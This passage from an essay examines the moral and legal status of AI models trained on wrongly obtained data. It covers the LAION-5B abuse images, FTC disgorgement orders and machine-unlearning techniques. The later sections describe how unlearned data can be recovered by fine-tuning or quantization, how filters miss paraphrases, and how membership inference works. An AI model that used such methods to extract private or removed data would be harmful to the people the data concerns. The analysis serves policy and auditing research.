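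The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has a related theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting where people shared the information. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. A hospital may forward a patient's letter to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory also explains why gathering scattered public facts about someone can violate their privacy.

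A developer who copies the leaked letter into a dataset violates the norms of medical confidence, regardless of what happens next. If the model later gives a stranger the diagnosis, that is a second violation. But if the weights retain nothing about the patient, the model passes on no information about the patient. Contextual integrity therefore supports a claim about the weights mainly when they contain the information. Goetze's argument is about unauthorized use, so it applies even if the weights retain nothing.

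### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

A developer that scraped data wrongly is responsible for doing so, but a clinic that downloads the finished model to translate its leaflets took no part in the scraping. *Large image datasets* (2020) nevertheless suggests that a tainted dataset burdens everything built on it, and calls this the "blood diamond effect". On this view, even someone who makes art with a pre-trained image model shares the burden of images collected without consent. The comparison with diamonds works best for paying customers, whose money rewards the developer and encourages more scraping. It works less well for the clinic, which gives the developer little or nothing by downloading free weights.

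Moral philosophers have debated for decades whether innocent people owe anything for benefits that came from a wrong. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt argues that they sometimes do. He imagines an island of farmers who each need 200 kilos of a root crop a year. One of them secretly diverts an underground river to improve her own harvest, but the plan goes wrong. Her crop and a neighbor's fail, while another neighbor's harvest doubles to 400 kilos. The culprit then dies. Butt thinks the duty to feed the neighbor whose crop failed falls on the farmer whose harvest doubled, because her gain came from the act that ruined her neighbor. He thinks this even though the island's most productive farmer, who always grows 700 kilos, could more easily spare the food.

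Robert Fullinwider had rejected such duties with a different example. Someone pays to have a driveway repaved, but an enemy tricks the construction crew into repaving the next-door neighbor's instead, and the neighbor comes home to find the work done. Fullinwider thinks it would be generous for the neighbor to reimburse the victim, but not obligatory. Butt replies that the example is persuasive only because it assumes the full price is due. If the work cost £500 but the neighbor would have paid only £200 for it, the neighbor may owe £200. Nobody has to pay so much that they end up worse off than if the wrong had never happened, and the wrongdoer should normally pay first. By this standard, the clinic would owe no more than the model is worth to it, and nothing if the developer compensated everyone.

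In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens (2014) deny that benefiting from a wrong is enough to create a special duty to its victims. Suppose a bomb drives two strangers into the same café, where they meet, and they later build a profitable business together. The two owe the bomber's victims nothing special. However, someone who receives a stolen car as a gift has to return it. Barry and Wiens explain the difference by whether keeping the benefit sustains the harm, for instance because the victim still has a claim to what was taken.

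Weights that hold a memorized novel resemble the stolen car, at least if the novelist has a moral claim to control copies of the text. For a web page that left no recoverable trace, the café is the closer comparison. But Barry and Wiens also allow a victim's claim to pass to something of equal value. If a thief keeps the stolen car and gives away his old one, the victim has a claim to the old one. By the same reasoning, a developer that avoided license fees has kept money that may belong to the owners, even if none of their work is in the weights. That claim would be to the money and would not show that anything is wrong with the weights.

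An innocent recipient's duty can weaken with time, because if she has built her life around the car, returning it might leave her worse off than if she had never received it. Barry and Wiens deny this excuse to anyone who even suspected that the gift had a dubious origin. After years of publicity about scraping and piracy, few AI companies that build on someone else's model could honestly claim that they suspected nothing.

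### Taking nothing, taking little and helping others

The simplest argument against a lasting moral claim is that learning from a work takes nothing from its owner. Goetze replies that using something against its owner's wishes can be wrong even if nothing is taken, as when someone secretly copies another person's notes. But it is hard to object to training without also objecting to an art student who copies a master's style.

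Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses two attempts by the philosopher James McIntyre to explain why training AI on creators' work might wrong them when human learning from it does not. In the first, creators have a broad right over their work, similar to a patent, which is outweighed by a human learner's freedom of thought, a freedom AI models lack. McIntyre doubts, however, that creators have so broad a right. His second attempt compares websites to galleries, which may forbid photography while letting visitors look. Bozenhard objects that this protects website owners, over whom most artists have little power. Meta trains on public Instagram posts, for example, but an illustrator who relies on Instagram for customers can't easily leave.

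Bozenhard proposes instead that human creators bear "inspirational responsibility". We can ask a novelist to justify borrowing from Homer, praise her for doing it well or blame her for plagiarism. An AI model can't be held responsible for what it learns, and Bozenhard sees this as a basis for restricting training. But the developer can be held responsible for its choice of data. Bozenhard anticipates this reply and worries that responsibility might then be spread too widely, yet the company that selected a dataset is usually easy to identify. The theory gives a good reason to hold developers to account, but it is less clear that it makes training wrong or that it applies to weights already in use.

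Goetze also argues for treating models differently from human artists because generators work so fast and on such a scale that they take income from artists, many of them already badly paid, while large technology companies profit. This may be the most serious harm to artists, but it doesn't depend on how the data was collected. A generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could take the same commissions from an illustrator, just as power looms took work from weavers without any theft. Goetze accepts that the injustice would persist even if developers paid royalties.

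Defenders of training also point out that each contribution is tiny, and that leaving one holiday photograph out of billions would not noticeably change the model. Small shares limit what each person is owed, but they don't show that the total is zero. A clerk who takes one cent from each of a million bank accounts is still a thief and owes $10,000. If a developer owed $100 million for a dataset of 5.8 billion images, the owners would receive less than two cents per image.

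Some contributions are much larger. Users of Stable Diffusion found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to their prompts produced better fantasy scenes, and he reported less interest in his commissioned work. Size is also the wrong measure for privacy, because the sentence with the patient's diagnosis is a negligible part of the training data but the part the patient most wanted to keep secret. The owner of the holiday photograph has lost neither money nor privacy, and can complain only that nobody asked permission. That complaint seems to justify a right to refuse future use more than a claim on the existing model.

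A third defense is that models help people who had no part in the wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to survive. The hiker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, a model's benefits can be a good reason to keep using it, but the developer still owes the people who were wronged. Most developers have a weaker excuse than the hiker, because they faced no emergency and could have asked first or used other data.

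### Abusive research, Henrietta Lacks and Roman wine

Scientists have faced a similar question about data from atrocities. In 1942 and 1943, Nazi doctors at Dachau immersed about 300 prisoners in ice water to study hypothermia, and 80 to 90 of them died. Some later researchers wanted to use the results, but in 1990 the physician Robert Berger concluded that the records were too unreliable to be of scientific value. By contrast, some surgeons still find Eduard Pernkopf's anatomical atlas more detailed than any alternative, although its illustrators drew some of the plates from the bodies of people the Nazi regime had executed. In 2017 Rabbi Joseph Polak argued that surgeons may use the atlas to help patients if they disclose its origin.

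This comparison suggests that people can use the product of a terrible wrong for a good purpose, under certain conditions. The comparison fails for most training data, because the Dachau doctors tortured people to produce their data, whereas novelists and photographers made their works freely and the alleged wrong was in taking them. The doctors' wrong was also far graver.

Henrietta Lacks's case is closer in this respect, because the wrong was in how her cells were taken. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her cervical tumor without asking whether researchers could use them. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *Significant Research Advances Enabled by HeLa Cells*, the cells became the first human cells that could grow and divide endlessly in a laboratory, and researchers still use them widely. Redress came late and did not end that use. Her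 grave in Virginia got a headstone only in 2010, according to ScienceBlogs' *Marking the magnificent memory of Henrietta Lacks* (2010). In 2013 NIH agreed with her family that scientists would have to apply for access to the cells' genome data, with relatives on the panel that reviews requests. Her estate sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher for unjust enrichment and settled in 2023.

Henrietta Lacks's cells are a poor comparison for a large model. Every one of them descends from her and carries her DNA, while a large model has millions of sources and retains almost nothing of most of them. Her case is more useful for thinking about a model trained to imitate one singer's voice.

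Roman jurists disagreed about who owned a new thing made from another person's material. One school favored the owner of the material and the other favored the maker. Justinian's *Institutes* (2.1.25), a sixth-century legal textbook, adopts a compromise. If the new thing can be turned back into its material, it belongs to the owner of the material. Otherwise it belongs to the maker. A silver cup can be melted down, so it belongs to whoever owned the silver, but wine belongs to the winemaker because nobody can turn it back into grapes.

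Applied to weights, this rule gives a result close to inheritance by content. A memorized novel is like the silver, since its text can be recovered, while a typical web page is like the grapes. The rule counts against Goetze's example of stolen grain, because a cake can't become grain again and so belongs to the baker. But the baker would still owe the grain's owner. The *Institutes* let the owner of stolen purple thread sue the thief even after it had been woven into cloth. If someone built a house with another person's beams, their owner could not have them pulled out, but could claim double their value. The stated purpose was to avoid demolishing buildings.

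The Roman jurists had to award a single object, the wine, to one person, and the grapes it was made from were gone. With a model, the novelist still has her novel after training, and extracting the novel from the weights leaves them intact, so neither side has to lose what it has. The rule also gives the wrong answer on privacy, because a patient does not want the diagnosis back and is worse off if it can be recovered from the weights.

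### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of more than five billion links to web images, with captions, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known abuse images and found more than 1,000 matches, about one for every six million images in the dataset, although they had checked only part of it.

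Most defenses of training fail for the images of child sexual abuse in LAION's dataset. The children could not consent, and the images were produced by abusing them. Nobody would excuse using the images because each one barely changed the weights. Fortune (2023) reports the researchers' view that the images probably helped AI tools generate harmful outputs and reinforced the abuse of real victims, some of whom appear repeatedly. Public chats quoted by 404 Media show that the leaders of LAION, a nonprofit, knew their scraping might pick up such material.

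*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) told people who held datasets derived from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. It recommended that developers retire models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures, and that distribution of those models stop where feasible. It did not call for destroying every model trained on the dataset.

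LAION took the dataset offline when the report appeared. It then worked with child protection organizations to remove 2,236 links, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The same month, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describing this as the planned retirement of a model it no longer maintained. Copies of the weights that other people had already made stayed online. Goetze noted that it was unclear how many models still in use had been trained on the abuse images.

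Thiel's advice depended on what a model could do, because a model without safety measures is easier to use for making new abuse images. A model can have that ability without training on abuse images, since it can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. A developer could therefore remove every abuse image, retrain the model and still have a dangerous one. Another model might have trained on a few abuse images and be unable to generate anything similar. Training it would still have wronged the victims, and some of them might reasonably want it deleted. But if its weights retain nothing of the images, deleting it would mainly express respect for the victims, whereas withdrawing a model that can generate abuse images also prevents further harm.

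### Destruction, payment, credit or restraint

Destroying a model is the right response when its existence prolongs the wrong and no lesser remedy would stop it. A model that exists to imitate a singer who refused permission is a clear case. Destroying a general model would take a useful tool from many people and give the data's owners only the assurance that their data was no longer being used. US regulators have sometimes ordered destruction anyway, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement.

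Payment suits creators better, since most of them published their work and object to someone else profiting from it. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, propose a claim based on the developer's gain, separate from copyright and privacy law. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders over the use of their work in AI training. The *Bartz* settlement already paid authors for pirated books without affecting Anthropic's models. Dividing the money is harder. Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, say that when people can't simply return what they received, it is hard to decide how much is due, from whom and to whom. For billions of web pages worth a fraction of a cent each, a collective fund for writers and artists makes more sense than individual checks.

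Credit also matters to creators. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that creators have little control over the use of their data and earn little from it, while users can't tell whether outputs are trustworthy. Naming a source could help both groups when an output draws heavily on one work. But a list of five billion image links would give no creator meaningful recognition, and a patient whose letter leaked would want to remain anonymous.

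Restricting how a model is used can protect people whom money and credit don't help. Stability AI stopped users from using Rutkowski's name in prompts, but only after he objected publicly. Protecting the patient means blocking the model from revealing the diagnosis and not releasing the weights while they can reveal it. A developer that has already released them still owes it to the patient to release a version without the diagnosis and try to get users of the old one to switch.

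## What deletion would require

A developer who has to delete someone's data can erase it from the dataset, try to remove its effect on the weights, or destroy the whole model. Under the copy view, a novelist whose book the model has memorized can ask the developer to remove the book from the weights, or to destroy the model if that is impossible. An author whose text left no recoverable trace can only ask the developer to delete the copies in the dataset. Under the transformation view, what the developer must delete depends on whether the law permitted the training. If it did, the developer can generally keep the weights but may have to delete dataset copies it no longer needs, as the EU's text and data mining exception requires. If weights are something new, deleting the dataset is enough, and any remaining complaint is about outputs.

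Deletion requirements are most drastic under inheritance by origin, where the developer has to destroy the model. Removing an item's trace from the weights isn't enough, because the developer would still have made the model from that item. The developer may train a new model on the remaining data.

### Algorithmic disgorgement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to destroy models built from data they should not have used. The law firm Weil (2021) notes that in earlier cases, including one against Google and YouTube over children's privacy, the FTC let companies keep their algorithms even if they had to delete the data.

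Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about Facebook users and their friends through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave the company ten days to delete this data and everything that originated in it "in whole or in part", including algorithms and equations. The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. But according to the Benton Institute, Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint. The order probably mattered more as a precedent than as a way to get anything deleted.

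Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever, was still in business when it settled in 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe a face, unless the user had agreed to them. It also had 90 days to destroy any model developed even partly with biometric data from Ever's users, even if those users had consented. One user's photo was enough to require a model's destruction, whether or not the model retained anything of the photo. This is almost purely inheritance by origin, and Weil compares it to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, which keeps evidence out of court if the police found it through an illegal search.

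| Company | Source of the data | What it had to destroy besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | A Facebook app | Algorithms, equations and other work product |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos from its app | Face recognition models and algorithms |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Children who used a weight-loss app | Models and algorithms |
| Edmodo (2023) | Pupils who used its education software | Models and algorithms |
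| Amazon's Ring (2023) | Videos from customers' security cameras | Data products, including algorithms |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Pictures of suspected shoplifters and other customers | Algorithms and other products |

The FTC's settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo included a $1.5 million penalty. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes the settlement as the first to require model deletion under the US children's online privacy law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that the FTC might make model deletion a standard penalty even when a company's models were not the real issue. The agency has not required it in every case. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the deletion terms in Amazon's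 settlement over its Alexa voice assistant covered voice recordings, children's data and location data, while those in the Ring settlement also covered algorithms.

The main problem in Rite Aid's case was how the pharmacy chain used its system. According to the FTC, its face recognition produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes disgorgement based on data from disgorgement based on use. A use-based order can be justified even if the company collected every picture lawfully, because the model itself causes harm. A data-based order takes away something the company gained by breaking the law, even if the model is harmless.

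The FTC relied mainly on companies' own statements to check compliance. Everalbum had to confirm the deletions under penalty of perjury and send a compliance report after a year, and Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The FTC could also demand records from Everalbum within ten days, interview its employees and pose as a customer, but the order did not require anyone to test the company's remaining models. In January 2022 Everalbum, by then called Paravision, reported that it had destroyed the models. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* says that the FTC agreed to make the report public at a privacy group's request. The report is fairly good evidence, since lying in it would be a crime, but it is still the company's own account. The law firm Mintz (2024) concludes that FTC orders have led to the destruction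 of algorithms.

The FTC now seems less keen on requiring deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador, who describes deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" but does not rule it out. In March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion and no payment. OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, in breach of its own privacy policy. Clarifai later deleted the photos and the face recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), but the company certified the deletion to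 the agency on 7 April.

All of these cases involved data from a particular app, service or chain of stores. If a large language model were trained on billions of lawfully collected pages and a single leaked letter, Everalbum's "in whole or in part" rule would require the developer to destroy the entire model. That would be hard to justify if the developer had collected the letter by accident and the model retained nothing of it.

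### Court orders to destroy infringing copies

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act gives courts a similar power. A court that rules for the copyright owner may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights, and of molds, master tapes and other articles for producing such copies. If weights are an infringing copy of a novel, the court can order their destruction. Even if they are not a copy, the novelist could argue that they are an article for producing infringing copies, like a master tape. She would then have to show that the model's outputs infringe, but might not have to prove what the weights contain.

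This power gives the copy question large financial consequences, because the cost of destroying a model has little to do with the value of any one work. Statutory damages for a novel are at most $150,000. Meta reported using about 7 million hours of processor time to train Llama 3.1 70B, which would cost $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A single novelist who could credibly threaten to have the model destroyed would therefore have far more leverage in settlement talks than the damages alone would give. The Atlantic points out that a destruction order could force a company to retrain from scratch on properly licensed material, which would add license fees to the computing bill.

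Judges do not have to use this power, and "other reasonable disposition" allows milder orders. A judge could let the developer keep the model if it buys a license, or give it time to train a replacement. The Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing six works in its models but did not order it to destroy the models. For a general-purpose model with one memorized novel, an order like the Munich court's makes more sense than destruction, as long as the developer has a practical way to remove the novel.

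### Retraining without the item

The most reliable way to remove an item is to train a new model without it. The developer finds and deletes every copy of the item in the dataset, then trains from random weights on what is left. The item cannot influence the new weights, because the training program never processes it. The developer then has to replace the old model and delete its weights, including backups and versions saved during training.

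Finding every copy is difficult. Suppose someone asks a developer to remove all pictures of her from an image dataset. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) asks whether the request should cover family photos, or pictures where she is in the background. Software for finding such pictures also makes mistakes. The many copies and quotations of a famous novel raise the same difficulty.

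They argue, more fundamentally, that removing an item does not remove what the model can learn from the rest of the data. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. The dataset contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it contained people's own holiday photos from places such as Disney World. CommonCanvas generated a recognizable Mickey when prompted with "Mickey Mouse". Removing every trace of the character would have required deleting those photos too, and perhaps other cartoon mice.

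The same can happen with personal data. If a developer deletes one patient's records and retrains, the new model may still have learned from similar patients how age, address and symptoms relate to a disease. A user who types in those details about the patient may get a correct guess at the diagnosis. Bogen and colleagues argue that this may not matter if the patient objected to the developer using the records without consent, since the guess rests on other people's data and the user's prompt. If the patient objected that strangers could learn the diagnosis, retraining has not fully solved the problem.

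Retraining is still useful despite this limit. A model cannot work out 300 pages of a particular novel, or Jana Brandt's exact date of birth, by generalizing from other data, so removing every copy from the training data leaves it unable to reproduce them except by luck. Most of what a retrained model can still generate, such as a character, a style or a likely diagnosis, is something the data's owner could not have claimed as a memorized item anyway.

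### Sharded training

SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", reduces retraining by limiting in advance how far any item's influence can spread. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) designed it to meet the strict standard that training on an item and then unlearning it must give the same distribution of possible models as never training on it. The standard refers to a distribution because training involves random choices, so two models trained on identical data can have different weights.

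Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model to classify a million patient records and expects some patients to withdraw their consent. The group would use SISA as follows.

1. It divides the records at random into 20 shards of 50,000, and divides each shard into 50 slices of 1,000.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, without sharing any information between the models. Each model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on up to all 50. The training program saves the weights after every step.
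3. To classify a new patient, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote.

Now a patient whose record is in slice 25 of shard 7 withdraws consent. The other 19 models never processed the record, so they stay as they are. The hospitals delete the record, reload the weights that model 7 had after slice 24, and repeat steps 25 to 50. They also delete the weights saved in the original steps 25 to 50, because the record influenced them.

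Step 1 trains on one slice, step 2 on two slices, and so on, so if each step makes the same number of passes through its data, the whole shard takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units of work. Steps 25 to 50 account for 975 of these, or about 76 percent. Since the shard is a twentieth of the whole, the deletion costs about 3.8 percent of a full retraining. It would have cost 5 percent if the record had been in slice 1, and only 0.2 percent if it had been in slice 50. With R slices, the average share of the shard's work that has to be repeated is:

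2/3 + 1/(3R)

With 50 slices this is 67 percent, so a typical deletion takes about 3.4 percent of the work of full retraining and is about 30 times faster. Most of the saving comes from the shards, since slicing alone would make a typical deletion only 1.5 times faster, even with an unlimited number of slices.

The savings shrink quickly if the hospitals collect several requests and process them together, because the requests usually fall in different shards. With S shards and K requests, the expected share of the data in affected shards is about:

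1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

| Requests in one batch | Share of the data in affected shards (20 shards) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Sixty patients out of a million are therefore enough to remove nearly all the benefit of sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped saving time above about three requests per shard. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests in several shards among SISA's weaknesses. Bourtoule and colleagues expected requests for only about one item in a million, based on figures on deletion requests to Google. But in a dataset of a billion items, that would still be a thousand requests, which would almost certainly affect all 20 shards.

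More shards would help, but each model would have less data to learn from. The researchers measured this trade-off with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard.

| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Less than 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (pictures of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Less than 2 percentage points |
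| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's top five guesses. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers started from a model already trained on public data and used SISA only for further training on another set of images. With ten shards, accuracy by the same measure fell by less than one point. This approach would suit hospitals that fine-tune a public model on patient records, provided nobody needs to delete anything from the public data.

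Researchers have since applied SISA to other classification tasks. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to delete an entire category from an image classifier, which would otherwise require retraining the whole network.

SISA is a poor fit for large language models. The developer would have to run 20 models for every answer and combine their predictions. If each model had 70 billion parameters, the thousand saved versions would take up 140 terabytes. Popular texts are a bigger problem, because copies and long quotations of *Harry Potter* would end up in every shard, and removing the book would mean retraining every model. SISA also doesn't help with models that developers have already trained in the ordinary way.

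A developer can reduce expected retraining by putting the items that people are most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. For instance, licensed articles whose contracts expire next year could go together. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this for a company whose users live in countries with different attitudes to privacy, and it reduced the expected retraining time further. They also warned that people from groups that a model treats unfairly may be more likely to ask for deletion, and that isolating their data could make the model treat them worse.

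### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead of retraining the model. Some of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the result is probably close to that of a retrained model. They estimate where the weights would have settled without the deleted item, move them there in a single step, and add random noise to hide any remaining difference. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that these methods work for simple models such as linear regression but have trouble with neural networks. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all of them were developed for models that classify, not for ones that generate text or images.

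For language models, developers more often run training in reverse on the item. To unlearn a text, the program shifts the weights so that the loss on that text goes up, while training as usual on other texts to preserve the model's abilities:

new weights = old weights + η × (∇L_delete − λ × ∇L_keep)

Here ∇L_delete is the change to the weights that would most quickly increase the loss on the unwanted text, and ∇L_keep is the corresponding change for the texts the model should still handle well. The step size η determines how far the weights move, and λ determines how much the program prioritizes the model's other abilities. After enough steps, the model assigns the unwanted text a low probability.

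That result doesn't show that the information is gone. The weights may still hold most of what the model learned from the text, along with a small adjustment that steers the model away from it. Bogen and colleagues therefore classify these methods as output suppression, not removal. They also note that the adjustment can change answers on unrelated subjects.

Researchers have tested whether models can recover unlearned information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and fine-tuned them on some of those facts. When tested on other facts from the set, which could not be guessed from the ones used in fine-tuning, the models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy. Fine-tuning could not have restored these facts if unlearning had removed them. Bogen and colleagues cite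 an experiment in which a model regained dangerous biological knowledge after further training on harmless, unrelated material.

Compression can undo unlearning too. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, so that each weight takes up four bits and the model runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83 percent afterward. Rounding can reverse the unlearning because these methods change each weight only slightly. For example, if unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.405, rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.4 either way.

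Stronger adjustments might survive rounding, but they tend to do more damage. Shi and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on the *Harry Potter* books and news articles in their *MUSE* benchmark. Most of the methods reduced word-for-word repetition, but they often made the models worse at other tasks and worked poorly when deletion requests were repeated. After seven of the eight methods, a statistical test could still reveal a good deal about which texts the model had trained on.

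These experiments are about two years old, and newer methods may do better, but the experiments still show what a convincing test should include. A developer who says a model has unlearned a patient's letter should fine-tune the model on similar letters, compress it, and check whether the diagnosis reappears. Asking the unmodified model about the patient a few times is not enough.

Even successful unlearning doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. If someone pastes in the patient's letter, the model can discuss the diagnosis as well as it could before. This is a problem for developers who want to prevent dangerous uses, but it does little to weaken the patient's position, because whoever pastes in the letter already has it.

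### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model generates before the user sees it. It may compare the text with a list of protected passages, or use another AI model to judge whether it is objectionable. If the filter flags the text, the service blocks the answer or generates a new one, but the weights do not change.

A filter usually needs information about forbidden material to recognize it. A service that promises never to reveal Jana Brandt's birth date has to keep a record of the date, or else block every birth date it might give for her. Facebook had this problem when it asked people to upload their intimate pictures so that it could stop others from sharing them. A company can store a digital fingerprint instead of the material itself, but a filter that relies on exact fingerprints will miss a passage with one changed word, or a diagnosis that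 the model gives in French.

The law may still require only a filter. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the scope of the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain search results about them removed. It held that Google had to suppress the results on its European sites, but not necessarily worldwide, and the ruling did not necessarily require Google to erase the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues see suppressing a model's outputs as the closest equivalent. By this reasoning, someone who objects only that a chatbot reveals an old conviction would not need a new model. But a filter does not make the weights anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's test.

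### Costs and legal demands

Approximate unlearning costs far less than retraining. Suppose a developer wants to remove a novel of 100,000 tokens from a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B. Ten passes over the novel, plus the same amount of other text to preserve the model's abilities, come to 2 million tokens. The original training used about 15 trillion, more than 7 million times as many. So if retraining takes 7 million processor hours, the adjustment takes about one. The developer would need several attempts and a lot of testing, but the total might still be thousands of dollars, compared with $14 million for retraining.

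California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which it can extend to 90. Retraining the model on 2,000 processors would take nearly five months.

| Method | Cost | Demands it could meet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting only the dataset | Very low | Destruction of unlawful source files, as in the *Bartz* settlement | Leaves memorized items in the weights |
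| Destroying the model | Loss of the model | Algorithmic disgorgement, or destruction of an infringing copy | Also destroys what the model learned from lawful data |
| Retraining without the item | A full training run | Erasure of personal data or a memorized work from the weights | The new model may still generate something similar |
| SISA | A few percent of a training run for one request, plus storage and some accuracy | The same as retraining | The developer must set it up before training |
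| Approximate unlearning | A tiny fraction of a training run | A duty to take reasonable steps; perhaps erasure, if the item survives no realistic attack | Hard to prove that the item is gone |
| Output filter | A small amount for every output | An order against particular outputs | The weights stay the same |

A developer can also retrain after a disgorgement order, since a new model built only from lawful data is not a product of the unlawful data. Approximate unlearning cannot satisfy such an order, however little of the data remains in the weights.

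Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators look at whether a developer made reasonable efforts to remove the data and suppress related outputs, without expecting perfect results. That standard is sensible for the many people with minor complaints, but what counts as "reasonable" should depend on the harm. A company whose model reveals medical records should have to do more than add a weak filter.

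A cheaper compromise is to wait until the next model to remove the data. AI companies regularly train new models anyway, and leaving an item out of the next dataset takes little more work than finding it. In the earlier example, the developer could block the patient's diagnosis with a filter at once, try to make the model unlearn it within weeks, and leave the letter out of the next model's training data. Once that new model was ready, the developer would have no good excuse for keeping the old one in use.

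### Weights that other people have downloaded

All of these methods require the developer to control the weights. After publishing them, a developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove the file, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. When Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, copies remained online. Many users also have fine-tuned or compressed versions under different names, and these may retain the same memorized items.

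A legal order has similar limits. The FTC's order against Everalbum applied to the company, its staff and others who worked with it and knew of the order. Rite Aid had to direct third parties to delete the pictures and algorithms they had received, which is feasible if a company knows who those parties are. A developer whose model has been downloaded anonymously millions of times doesn't know who has it. The novelist or patient could pursue individual holders of the weights, but would first have to find them, often in other countries.

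Releasing a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it. Filters help even less, because each user has to add one, as Bogen and colleagues point out. A corrected version can also draw attention to what the developer removed. Someone with both versions can compare the probabilities each gives to various texts, and a sharp drop for one patient's name would suggest what to look for in the old version. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs to test them for sensitive material before release, while it can still remove an item from every copy that exists.

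## What auditors may hold, inspect and prove

A university that wants to test what an open-weight model retains of patients' letters first has to download the weights. Under the copy view, the download itself can be a reproduction, so Cooper and colleagues copied *Harry Potter* when they saved Llama 3.1 70B to a disk. In the US they would have a strong fair use defense, since they ran the model to measure it and nobody would skip buying the novel as a result. They would need a separate defense for giving the weights to another lab to check the findings. If the weights contain personal data, a European university also needs a legal basis for storing them.

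Treating weights as something new makes auditing easiest for researchers but gives the people affected the weakest grounds for demanding an audit. The university only has to follow the developer's license. The patient has no right of access to the weights, and the novelist can't ask a court to have them examined as a possible copy of her book, though she can still sue over the copies made for training and demand to see the dataset.

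### Membership inference

Someone who cannot see the dataset can look for signs of it in the model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried it in an early study, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), on models trained on hospital discharge records. Finding that a person's record was in that data reveals that the person was in the hospital.

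Training on a text usually lowers the model's loss on it. A low loss may also mean that the text is easy to predict, so a tester needs a comparison. The strongest methods test for a poem that appeared on a single website roughly as follows.

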